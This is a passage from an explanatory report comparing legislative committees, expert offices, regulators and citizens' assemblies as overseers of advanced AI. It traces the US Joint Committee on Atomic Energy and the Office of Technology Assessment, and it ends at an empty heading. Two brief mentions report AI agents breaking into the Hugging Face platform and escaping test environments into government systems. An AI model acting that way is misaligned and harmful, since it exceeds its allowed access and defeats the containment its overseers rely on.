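# Legislative committees and dedicated government bodies for advanced AI policy

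## What kinds of body can oversee AI policy, and what powers each has

Governments oversee new technologies through several kinds of body: committees of elected legislators, offices of expert advisers, temporary commissions, regulators, ministries and, in recent years, assemblies of citizens picked by lottery. Some can write law, others can only give advice, and very few can order a company to stop what it is doing. Legislators in several countries now disagree about which type of body should handle the most capable AI systems, and whether AI needs a body of its own. The US Congress created a committee for atomic energy in 1946 and now has proposals before it to do something similar for AI.

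### Terms that a mandate has to define

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

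Laws and authors define AGI and frontier models differently, and these definitions matter when a body's authority depends on them. A committee with authority only over AGI has nothing to oversee until someone decides that AGI exists. A committee for frontier models can start work immediately, but it stops overseeing each model once newer ones overtake it, even if the older model is still widely used.

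Whether a committee on recursive self-improvement would have anything to oversee today depends on how the term is defined. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* described it in September 2026 as capable AI systems helping to develop more powerful successors. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing AI models, defined it more strictly in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that November, as AI building more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham read the passage to MPs, in an exchange transcribed by the MP Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development. That would give a committee something to oversee now under City AM's definition, but under the institute's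 it might have to wait anywhere from a few months to years.

### Committees of legislators

Legislatures divide their work among committees partly because members cannot be experts on everything (U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, 2023). Committees gather information, compare possible laws, oversee the executive and investigate wrongdoing, according to *Committee Types and Roles* (Heitshusen, 2011).

A standing committee is a permanent committee with a fixed subject area. The chamber creates it in its own rules, fills it with its own members and can abolish it by changing the rules. In the US Congress, these committees hold legislative jurisdiction, which is the right to receive bills on a subject, amend them and report them (send them to the full chamber for a vote). A bill usually fails if its committee does not act on it.

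A chamber creates a select committee by resolution, for a particular subject and often for a limited time. The usual reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2014), is that an emerging issue fits no existing committee or cuts across several. The Senate decides whether a select committee may report legislation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Committees*. A committee's name is not a reliable guide to its powers. The House's select committee on intelligence, for example, works in many ways like a standing committee, according to a later edition of *Committee Types and Roles*. Most select committees have shorter lives. The House adopts its rules every two years, and a new majority can let a select committee lapse, as it did with the select committee on the climate crisis in January 2023.

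In the UK Parliament, the term "select committee" also covers permanent committees that scrutinise government departments. They question ministers and publish reports, but they do not take bills through the House. One of them, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. Each committee's remit depends on the department it examines, so reorganising departments can change what a committee covers.

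Joint committees have members from both chambers, and both chambers must agree to create one. A joint committee created by statute lasts until another statute ends it, while one created for a single inquiry ends with its report. In the US Congress, the chair usually alternates between the chambers, and joint committees normally cannot report legislation, though there are exceptions, such as a 2011 deficit-reduction committee that had the power to consider legislative proposals. Australia's two houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. The opposition Coalition proposed it and the government agreed, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee had until 30 November to examine 13 areas.

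### Advisers, regulators, ministries and citizens

A legislature's technology assessment office employs experts to analyse a technology's likely effects and the policy options. The legislature creates and funds the office, and can close it by withdrawing the funding. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a survey of 68 countries that the union keeps up to date, lists AI reports from such offices in the UK and Germany. Austria's parliament has no such office and commissions this work from an institute of the national academy of sciences.

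Expert commissions answer a specific question and then usually dissolve. A government or a legislature appoints the members, who may be scientists, lawyers, former officials or a mixture of experts and sitting legislators. South Australia announced a royal commission on AI in 2026. Some become permanent, such as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress every year.

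A regulatory agency is a body created by statute that can write binding rules, inspect, license or punish, within limits set by the legislature. Officials run it, with specialist staff, and it lasts until the legislature repeals or replaces its statute. A body called an agency may not have all these powers. For example, El Salvador's National Artificial Intelligence Agency, created by a February 2025 law, registers AI projects and drafts guidelines on assessing risk, which are much weaker powers than licensing.

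A minister heads a cabinet department, which carries out government policy as well as supervising others. In the United States, only an act of Congress can create or abolish a department, while a British prime minister can merge or split departments without legislation. Canada has a minister for AI but no AI department, and Australia has announced an Office of AI inside the prime minister's own department.

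A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary residents chosen by lottery to resemble the population. A government, a parliament or a private organisation convenes it. The members hear experts over several sessions, agree on recommendations and then disband. Nobody has to follow the recommendations unless the convener has promised to.

### Five powers

The first power is the right to be told about incidents. Without a legal duty to report, officials learn of an incident when the company chooses to tell them or when the press reports it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a letter published by the UK Parliament included a question about which reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting as one of ten gaps in British AI safety law.

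The rules of the House and Senate let standing committees of Congress compel testimony and documents by subpoena, a legally binding order, and anyone who refuses can be prosecuted for contempt. UK select committees can also summon witnesses and papers, but the House of Commons has few practical means of punishing someone who does not attend. Committees often depend on goodwill, even from their own government, and informal requests can be slow. The UK's Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, informally asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute and waited almost two months for confirmation.

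Inspection means testing the AI system itself, or examining how its developer trains and contains it. Documents are a poor substitute, because the developer has decided what to measure and write down. The AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent, so it cannot test a model that a company withholds. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

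Legislatures have the power to write or report law, and they share some of it with agencies, which write detailed rules under a statute. Agencies and ministers can order a developer to stop, but only where a statute gives them that power. A committee that wants a company to stop has to persuade its chamber to pass a law or persuade an official to use an existing one.

| Body | Right to be told of events | Compel testimony and documents | Inspect systems | Write or report law | Order a developer to stop |
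|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee | Only where a statute says so | Yes, in the US Congress | Only with the developer's consent | Reports bills, where it has jurisdiction | No |
| Select committee | Only where a statute says so | In the US, if its resolution grants it; yes for UK departmental committees | Only with the developer's consent | Sometimes in the US; UK departmental committees recommend | No |
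| Joint committee | Only where a statute says so | If its resolution or statute grants it | Only with the developer's consent | Rarely | No |
| Technology assessment office | No | Usually not | Only with the developer's consent | No; sets out options | No |
| Expert commission | No | Some, such as royal commissions | Rarely | No; recommends | No |
| Regulatory agency | If its statute grants it | If its statute grants it | If its statute grants it | Writes binding rules under its statute | If its statute grants it |
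| Cabinet department | Under the laws it administers | Under the laws it administers | Under the laws it administers | Proposes bills; writes rules under statute | Under the laws it administers |
| Citizens' assembly | No | No | No | No; recommends | No |

An agency can hold nearly every power in the table, but only after legislators draft and pass a statute granting it those powers. In Congress that work starts in a committee, so committees and agencies are less like rivals than people sometimes suggest.

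### The case for a dedicated body

Supporters of a dedicated body usually start by pointing out that legislatures divide AI policy among many committees. The US House has 20 standing committees with 104 subcommittees, and the Senate has 16 with 70, according to a Congressional Research Service guide (2017, with figures since updated for the 2025–2026 Congress). AI affects defence, trade, courts, schools and energy, so many of these committees have some claim to jurisdiction over it. Egypt's parliament sent a single AI bill to four committees.

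In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described Britain as having many regulators that deal with some AI harms but no single body to co-ordinate them. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed its own programme, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. The two sets of proposals may well be compatible, but ministers have to work out how.

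Companies also know far more about their systems than legislators do. The business committee found that Britain lacks independent verification of developers' safety claims, and that government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. A permanent committee specialising in AI would let members and staff build up knowledge over years, instead of losing it when a temporary committee dissolves.

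Legislation can also take years to follow a committee's inquiry. Australia's Senate set up a select committee on AI in March 2024, and the committee delivered its final report about eight months later, in November. The Australian Government (2026) replied on 1 April 2026, some sixteen months after the report, and has said that legislation should reach parliament early in 2027. Most of the delay came inside government after the committee had finished. It is not obvious that a different kind of committee would have shortened it, though one with the right to report its own bills might have.

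### The objections

Critics can object that a new body duplicates existing work. Australia's joint committee, for example, was in addition to a Senate inquiry into data centres, a state inquiry on the same subject and the South Australian royal commission. In June 2026, 45 members of the European Parliament addressed this objection when they asked for a standing committee on AI and robotics. *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues, 2026) states that the committee would not displace the work of others and that the aim was co-ordination, not centralisation. That is hard to arrange, because if the new committee receives bills, some existing committee loses them, and if it does not, it may have little power to co-ordinate.

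Their precedents are also weaker than they look, because none is a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. They cite a Council of Europe steering committee, a government council in Singapore, a Canadian committee on science in general and the Australian select committee that finished in 2024. They do not mention that Malta, an EU member state, has a permanent parliamentary committee on AI.

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. A specialised body is at risk because it deals with the same few companies year after year, needs their information and may hire from their staff. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to the UK's Society for Computers and Law (SCL). A general committee has less contact with the companies, but they may also find it easier to impress.

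The remaining objection is that a dedicated mandate can focus on the wrong risks. The same Lords committee thought the government worried too much about human extinction and too little about nearer dangers such as cyber attacks, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. By November 2026 the Commons business committee was writing about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. A mandate written around the concerns of 2024 might have barely covered such agents. One written today could become outdated too, which favours broad wording, but broad wording lets a committee spend its time on almost anything.

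None of the 68 countries in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's survey has a legislative chamber or permanent committee devoted only to AGI. The union relies on information from parliaments and last updated the survey on 25 May 2026, so it could have missed a small or very recent body.

It does list a growing number of committees on AI in general. Mexico has had a permanent commission on AI since October 2024. The commission's president, Senator Rolando Zapata, told Garduño about plans for a general AI law (*From Data to Principles*, 2025). Ireland created a joint committee in May 2025, and its first interim report made 85 recommendations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. Israel and Poland have subcommittees, and Brazil's lower house has a special committee that works mainly on one large AI bill.

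Malta's standing committee dates from July 2025 and covers information technology as well as AI. Parliament's standing order allows it to take up any digital issue that affects any part of society. In early 2026 it held hearings on digital education and training in technological skills.

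## 1945–1977: the US Congress gives atomic energy its own committee

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw nuclear weapons and nuclear power for the US Congress from 1946 to 1977. Its eighteen members supervised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear programme. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of whether Congress should copy the committee, describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the right to send bills to both chambers. Two scholars who studied its first fifteen years thought it was probably the most powerful committee Congress had ever had. By the 1970s critics thought it served the nuclear industry's interests, and Congress abolished it.

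### From Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act

On 6 September 1945, a month after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, two senators introduced plans for dealing with atomic energy. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first term, proposed a board of executive officials, but few people noticed. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee to study it and recommend laws. The Senate adopted Vandenberg's resolution three weeks later without debate. The House never acted on it because President Harry Truman's allies there wanted to keep atomic energy in the existing committees, which Democrats controlled.

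The War Department, which had run the secret wartime project to build the bomb, then drafted its own bill, which would have created a powerful commission under strong military influence. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October at the Truman administration's request. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee, which had good relations with the department. In the Senate, members fought over which committee should receive it, and several warned that choosing Military Affairs would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon.

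McMahon got around this dispute by proposing a temporary Senate committee just for atomic energy. He won Vandenberg's support first, and the Senate promptly agreed on 22 October. Unlike most temporary committees, the Special Committee on Atomic Energy could report legislation. Some senators wanted eighteen members. Vandenberg argued that a large committee would scatter responsibility and that the military would be more willing to trust a small one with secrets. The Senate settled on eleven. McMahon became chair, although supporters of the May-Johnson bill had argued for someone more senior.

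In November the White House began to doubt the May-Johnson bill, which left the president little power to remove the new commissioners, and Truman privately withdrew his support. McMahon's committee opened hearings on 27 November, and on 20 December he introduced a bill that put atomic energy under civilian commissioners whom the president could remove, with a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, by 256 votes to 79. Truman signed it on 1 August.

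Neither chamber debated the joint committee at length. Members talked mostly about patents, private companies' access to the technology, and whether the new Commission could keep secrets. Some were nervous about how much power they were giving the Commission. Representative Clare Boothe Luce spoke of its "vast dictatorial domestic powers", though she also feared for national security without it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease might explain why many members accepted such a strong committee to oversee the Commission.

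Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, suggested that Congress may also have been copying a wartime practice. The chairs of the appropriations and military affairs committees in both chambers had approved money for the bomb, hidden in other agencies' budgets, and had kept the secret. The drafters may have thought that a small group from both chambers could do so again. This is a guess, but it fits how little the drafters wrote about the new committee's procedures.

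### How Congress designed the committee

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up the joint committee in a section of only five paragraphs. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members of the same party from either chamber, so no party could hold more than ten of the eighteen seats. Members voted as a single body, so a motion backed by a majority of the eighteen passed even if most of the senators or most of the representatives opposed it.

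The 1946 Act let the members choose their own chair. They chose senators until 1953, when Representative Sterling Cole became chair. In 1954 Congress required the post to alternate between the chambers. Senators could join without giving up a seat on another committee, and no member faced a term limit. Turnover was low. Representatives Chet Holifield and Melvin Price joined the day after Truman signed the act and were still members 28 years later (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). By custom, party leaders also appointed members from the armed services and foreign relations committees, which gave those committees some influence over a subject they no longer controlled.

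Every bill that dealt mainly with the Commission or with atomic energy had to go to the joint committee. For most of the committee's existence, this shut out every other committee except the appropriations committees, which control spending. The members then reported to their own chambers, usually with identical bills and explanations. If the two chambers still passed different versions, the negotiators who settled the differences also came from the joint committee. Such negotiations were rarely needed, and only four of the Commission's annual authorisation bills went to them, the last for the 1963 budget. Green and Rosenthal saw a drawback in having only one committee's version of an atomic energy bill, because Congress normally has at least two to choose between.

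The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. This legal duty was continuous, so the committee's members did not have to know what to ask for. Members insisted on hearing about decisions while the Commission was still making them, which let them influence the outcome. The Commission sent a classified progress report every six months, and the two staffs were in contact every day. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy and required all other agencies to give the committee any information it requested on the subject.

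Much of this information was secret, and other committees could not see it. Senator Stuart Symington had been on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. The military had also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas. He joined the joint committee in 1971 partly to find out. The joint committee could also classify its own documents, which it kept in vaults, and an armed guard protected its offices. This secrecy probably made the executive branch more willing to share secrets with the committee, but few other members of Congress could tell whether it was doing a good job.

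The committee could subpoena testimony and documents, hire its own experts, consultants and technicians, and borrow people and facilities from government departments. It had about 20 staff, when the rules allowed most standing committees four professional staff and six clerks. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee had become partly an administrative body because it worked so closely with the Commission.

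From 1951 Congress also made the Commission wait before carrying out certain decisions. To share secret atomic data with another country, for example, the Commission had to put its plan before the committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. Later laws added similar waits for some electricity contracts and for the prices the government guaranteed for plutonium. Power Magazine, a trade publication, describes this as a veto over the actions of the Commission, the White House or the military. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy described a narrower power. Most of the provisions it listed only imposed a delay, which the committee could often waive. Congress could block agreements to share military information and materials with allies if both chambers passed a resolution within 60 days. But a delay gave the committee time to hold a hearing or threaten a bill, and it often got its way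 without doing either.

### The committee at work

The committee did not use most of these powers at first. Green and Rosenthal described it as fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing a cautious Commission to expand its programmes. The Spectator (1967), a British magazine, defended a new House of Commons select committee that was struggling with atomic energy by saying that even the American committee, with its much stronger legal position, had taken three years to become informed and influential.

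The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the committee much more to do. It replaced the 1946 Act and made commercial nuclear power possible for the first time. It also required the Commission to get an authorisation, a law permitting an agency to carry out a programme, before it built anything new or bought land. Until then the Commission had held a permanent authorisation, so the committee had little reason to write bills. From 1955 the committee wrote one every year. Congress broadened the requirement in 1957, and in 1963 extended it to everything the Commission did.

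The committee used these annual bills to start projects that the president's officials opposed. When its members were united, both chambers almost always sided with it, since few others in Congress knew or cared much about the subject. The committee had less success with the House Appropriations Committee, whose members saw it as an irresponsible newcomer. In one budget dispute, the joint committee had to keep the Senate in session until dawn to get a compromise that the Commission could accept.

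The committee's longest fight with the executive branch was over information. Lewis Strauss, a retired admiral, became chair of the Commission in 1953 and also advised President Dwight Eisenhower on atomic energy. Strauss withheld some information from the committee, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee in 1955 and 1956, led the opposition to him. The two men already disliked each other, partly because Strauss had refused to support the physicist Robert Oppenheimer against charges of disloyalty.

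In 1958 Strauss turned down another term. The committee's senators handled nominations to the Commission, and they agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he had assured them in public and closed hearings that he shared their view of how to run the Commission. McCone then repeatedly sided with the committee, even against Eisenhower's budget policies. The committee had been unable to make Strauss cooperate through the duty to inform alone, but it got what it wanted when the president needed it to confirm a new chair.

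The political scientist H. L. Nieburg reported in 1962 that people credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the nuclear submarine Nautilus from hostile admirals, and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the committee, but Green and Rosenthal thought that if ordinary committees had been in charge, the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. This is good evidence that the committee was influential, but weaker evidence that it was good at oversight, which can also involve stopping projects.

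### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the use of nuclear power and also regulate its safety. Its regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry, according to *Our History*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work. This was difficult in a new industry. The joint committee might have corrected the Commission when it favoured growth too heavily, but the committee's members wanted growth too. Green and Rosenthal thought this shared sense of mission set the committee apart from others more than anything else.

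Some members were uncomfortable with how close the relationship had become. Representative Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. When Symington joined in 1971, he was shocked by how much influence Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover had over the committee. Rickover ran the navy's programme for nuclear ships and submarines, which was costing billions of dollars.

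As more commercial reactors opened, groups concerned about safety argued that the Commission's two jobs were a conflict of interest. In the early 1970s the committee's members began to disagree about whether to turn it into a committee on energy in general. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chair of the Commission in 1973, reorganised its staff without the approval the committee usually required, and the committee did not stop her because its members were divided.

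In October 1974 the House voted 372 to 1 for the final version of a bill to split up the Commission, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*. President Gerald Ford signed it on 11 October. Two new agencies began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) wrote that separating the regulator from the promoter had led the way to credible oversight of the industry, although it was describing its own creation.

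Holifield, who sponsored the bill, had been on the joint committee since 1946, so it is difficult to argue that the whole committee was determined to protect the old arrangement. However, a history quoted by Atomic Insights, a blog on nuclear energy, describes the committee as a traditional obstacle to any reorganisation that might slow nuclear development, and says reformers had to overcome its resistance first. Both accounts could be right, because the committee was already losing influence by then. The day before the 372–1 vote, the House had assigned its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear energy as well. Later that autumn, Congress passed a bill requiring the joint committee's members to report to their own chambers every year, according to papers in the Ford Library.

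The committee had published an account of its own work in August 1974, describing itself as a watchdog that checked whether the nuclear programme was making adequate progress and spending public money well. Its staff visited laboratories and checked what the Commission told them. By then it held most of its hearings in public, and it had long pressed for less information to be secret. In 1973 it had also set up a subcommittee on licensing reactors. These points count in its favour. But by checking for adequate progress, the committee was also partly promoting the programme, though Congress had made the development of atomic energy a national policy. It also listed the programmes it had helped along, including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear ships, a new type of reactor and the use of radiation to preserve food.

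In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause published a 38-page study that portrayed the committee as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Activists in both parties also blamed the committee for failing to deal with the spread of nuclear technology to other countries. In January 1977 the House's Democratic majority stripped the committee of its power. The New York Times reported that liberals wanted to slow nuclear development and give more weight to public health, the environment and the risk of proliferation. The House was therefore changing its nuclear policy as well as its committee structure.

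The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 95-110* (1977) completed the abolition of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Senate passed the bill in March, both chambers agreed on the final text on 5 August, and President Jimmy Carter signed it on 20 September. The joint committee's files went to the ordinary committees that now shared its subject, with copies where more than one had a claim. The energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had to keep Congress "fully and currently informed", but now through all the relevant committees, as did the Defense and State Departments on national security matters. The law also made it harder for committees to borrow agency staff by requiring them to get permission first and pay for the staff.

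### The proposal to copy it for intelligence

The committee attracted new interest after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, an independent body that Congress and the president had set up to investigate the attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in its final report of July 2004. It proposed either a joint committee on intelligence modelled on the atomic energy committee, or a committee in each chamber that would both authorise the intelligence agencies' programmes and approve their funding.

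Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman introduced a bill in September 2004 that would have kept Congress from adjourning until each chamber had adopted one of these options. Representatives Christopher Shays and Carolyn Maloney introduced the same bill in the House. Senate leaders had asked a group of 22 senators to work out how to follow the 9/11 Commission's advice. On 9 October the Senate changed the powers of several of its committees without creating a joint committee. The intelligence bills that the two chambers passed that month did not include one either.

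Davis (2004), in *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, had assessed the idea for the Congressional Research Service within a month of the report, and the service updated the study in October. The study did not record why Congress passed over the proposed joint committee, but it listed obstacles that may well have influenced the decision. Most members of Congress had known little about atomic energy, so they mostly deferred to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 2004, almost all members cared about terrorism, and many had expertise in it. A joint committee that also covered homeland security would have taken work from nearly every other committee that writes laws.

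In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a resolution that never goes to the president. A new joint committee therefore could not have relied on the old committee's veto provisions, though the Congressional Research Service thought that aggressive use of spending reports might achieve something similar. It was also unclear how a joint committee would work if different parties controlled the House and the Senate, because that never happened between 1946 and 1977.

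The two intelligence committees already had the atomic energy committee's best-known power. When Congress created them in the 1970s, it copied the words "fully and currently informed" into their rules. If oversight was still dysfunctional in 2004, that wording alone had not been enough. The study concluded that the atomic energy committee had become powerful as much because of its members and circumstances as because of its legal powers. It also said that a small committee with so much control might fall into groupthink.

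The study included several weaker versions of the idea. In one, the two intelligence committees could have stayed separate but met jointly for part of the year, for example to write the annual intelligence bill. In another, members of a joint committee could have sat with the appropriations committees for discussions of intelligence spending, as up to three of the atomic energy committee's senators did from 1951.

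### What depended on a government monopoly

Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's fissionable material (the enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb in a reasonable time. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making the material or for atomic weapons, and Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind, with compensation. Anyone who gave away atomic secrets intending to harm the country could face the death penalty. The joint committee therefore oversaw a government-owned programme whose officials were legally required to keep it informed.

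Private companies build today's frontier models with private money, so the atomic energy committee's powers would not all apply to AI in the same way. This matters for the joint committees on AI that members of Congress proposed in 2026.

| Feature | Why it worked for atomic energy | With private AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep the committee informed | The Commission ran the programme | An agency can pass on only what it learns from companies |
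| Access to secrets | The government controlled the secrets | Companies hold them and can keep them unless the law says otherwise |
| Annual authorisation | Congress paid for the work | Investors and customers pay |
| Waiting periods | The Commission made the decisions | Companies decide what to train and release |
| Confirmation hearings | The Senate had to approve the Commission's members | Companies choose their own leaders |
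| Subpoena and expert staff | Congress provided them by law | Would carry over |
| Equal seats, exclusive jurisdiction and reporting to both chambers | Congress controls its own procedures | Would carry over |

Congress could replace some of what is missing by placing duties on the companies. Even in 1946, it let the Commission license private organisations, demand reports from them, and inspect laboratories that made fissionable material in their research. Before licensing each new commercial use of atomic energy, the Commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for another 90 days. A similar rule for AI might give a committee time to act before companies released a new kind of system, but it would need a regulator with the power to license AI.

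The period after 1954 is a closer comparison with AI, because private companies were by then building and running nuclear plants. The joint committee's power was still mostly over the Commission, through which it could influence the companies. Critics also began to accuse both bodies of promoting the industry they oversaw. Ending the government's monopoly did not prevent capture and may have made it more likely, by creating an industry with a financial interest in weak rules.

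Congress could grant exclusive jurisdiction over AI in the same way, but it would also be harder to win today because many committees already have a claim to AI. In 1945 atomic energy was so new that only the military affairs committees had a strong claim to it.

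## 1972–2026: the closing of Congress's technology office and the attempts to restore it

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on science and technology from 1974 to 1995. It mainly wrote long reports for committees and had no regulatory power. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, and some members have been trying to bring it back ever since. Five House members introduced the latest bill on 29 October 2026. It would reopen the office as the Congressional Office of Technology, and its sponsors give AI as one of their main reasons.

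### Why Congress wanted its own experts

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could hire its own experts, but in the 1960s most committees depended on the executive branch for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that the scientists who testified for a programme were often the ones who had thought of it and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes similar complaints from both parties. Charles Mosher, a Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

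*Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) traces the office to Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee. From 1967 Daddario proposed an agency that would warn Congress about the side effects of new technologies. Some critics expected it to become an "Office of Technology Harassment". Others, including the management writer Peter Drucker, argued that nobody can know the long-term effects of a technology. The idea went through at least five bills before it passed. By then the Johnson administration had misled Congress about the Vietnam War, and many members did not trust the Nixon administration's figures either. They wanted their own source of information. President Richard Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972.

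### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office. Each chamber's members were split evenly between the two parties, and the chair alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director, who sat on it without a vote. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, although Keiper found that it apparently never did. An advisory council had ten members from outside government and the heads of two other congressional agencies.

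A study usually began with a request from a committee's chair. The office wanted the agreement of the committee's most senior member from the other party, and it usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject. The board then had to approve the study. A small team of staff did most of the research and writing, helped by a panel of outside experts and interested groups who often disagreed. For a 1993 study of the drug industry's costs, the panel included economists, activists and company officials. Outside reviewers also checked the work.

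The finished report set out policy options without recommending one. This annoyed some members, and one leading congressman told the New York Times that Congress needed clear strategic advice. But a recommendation would have put the office on one side of a political argument, and it depended on both parties for its budget.

The office received $2 million in its first year and $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 dollars). Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985, but the office also used many contractors and consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. At its height it published 20 to 30 reports a year, each costing about half a million dollars. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, including background papers and shorter studies.

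### Early trouble over neutrality

The office was not neutral in its first years. Board members placed their own aides on its staff. Daddario, its first director, resigned suddenly in May 1977, and newspapers reported that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chair, had forced him out to make room for a Kennedy aide. Both men denied it. A Republican member quit the board, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation".

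The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor, insisted on choosing the staff himself. When one senator threatened to halve the office's budget if he went ahead, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. He left in early 1979 after a quarrel with another senator over a proposed study of population growth. John Gibbons, a physicist, then ran the office through what people later called its golden age. The office became more credible once politicians had less control over who worked there. The equal split of seats cannot explain the recovery by itself, because it had been there from the beginning.

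### Two reports with different results

In 1983 a congressional committee asked the office whether polygraph tests work. The staff reviewed published research rather than running experiments, and found no scientific support for using the tests to screen employees. In criminal investigations, the tests did better than chance but had error rates that could be significant. Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limits how employers can use polygraphs. Keiper thinks the law owed a lot to the office's report. The committee had asked a narrow question that existing research could answer, and Congress could act on the answer by passing an ordinary law.

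The office had less success with missile defence. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that the plan would work. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and experts from the programme and from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory questioned its accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, so Gibbons refused.

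In one paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing sensitive information, and described the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence. But it also praised the office's independence and found its quality controls as careful as those of other congressional agencies. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic representative, later defended the office, arguing that its staff could see the technology would not work as claimed and had simply reported this. Congress kept funding the programme. The office had clearly answered a technical question, but members had already taken sides on the policy, and many treated the answer as a political attack.

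### What scholars made of its neutrality

The main study of the office is *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), by the political scientist Bruce Bimber. He argued that the office had a strong reason to stay neutral because it answered to many committees and to both parties, any of which could hurt it, whereas an adviser to a president has only one employer to please. His argument challenged the common view that experts inevitably become politicised when they work for politicians.

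In 1991, a joint project by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. The researchers attributed this largely to the office's avoidance of firm positions, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

Others doubted that this kind of analysis can be neutral. In a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove argued that the office hid the value judgements involved in choosing what to study and which effects to count. Options can be slanted too, since someone has to decide which ones to include.

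Bimber also found that the office had a weaker formal place in lawmaking than the other agencies that serve Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of most bills that committees approve, so members see its work even if they don't seek it out. No bill required a technology assessment, so committees could ignore the office's reports, and few members would have noticed much difference in their daily work if the office had closed.

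### The decision to close it

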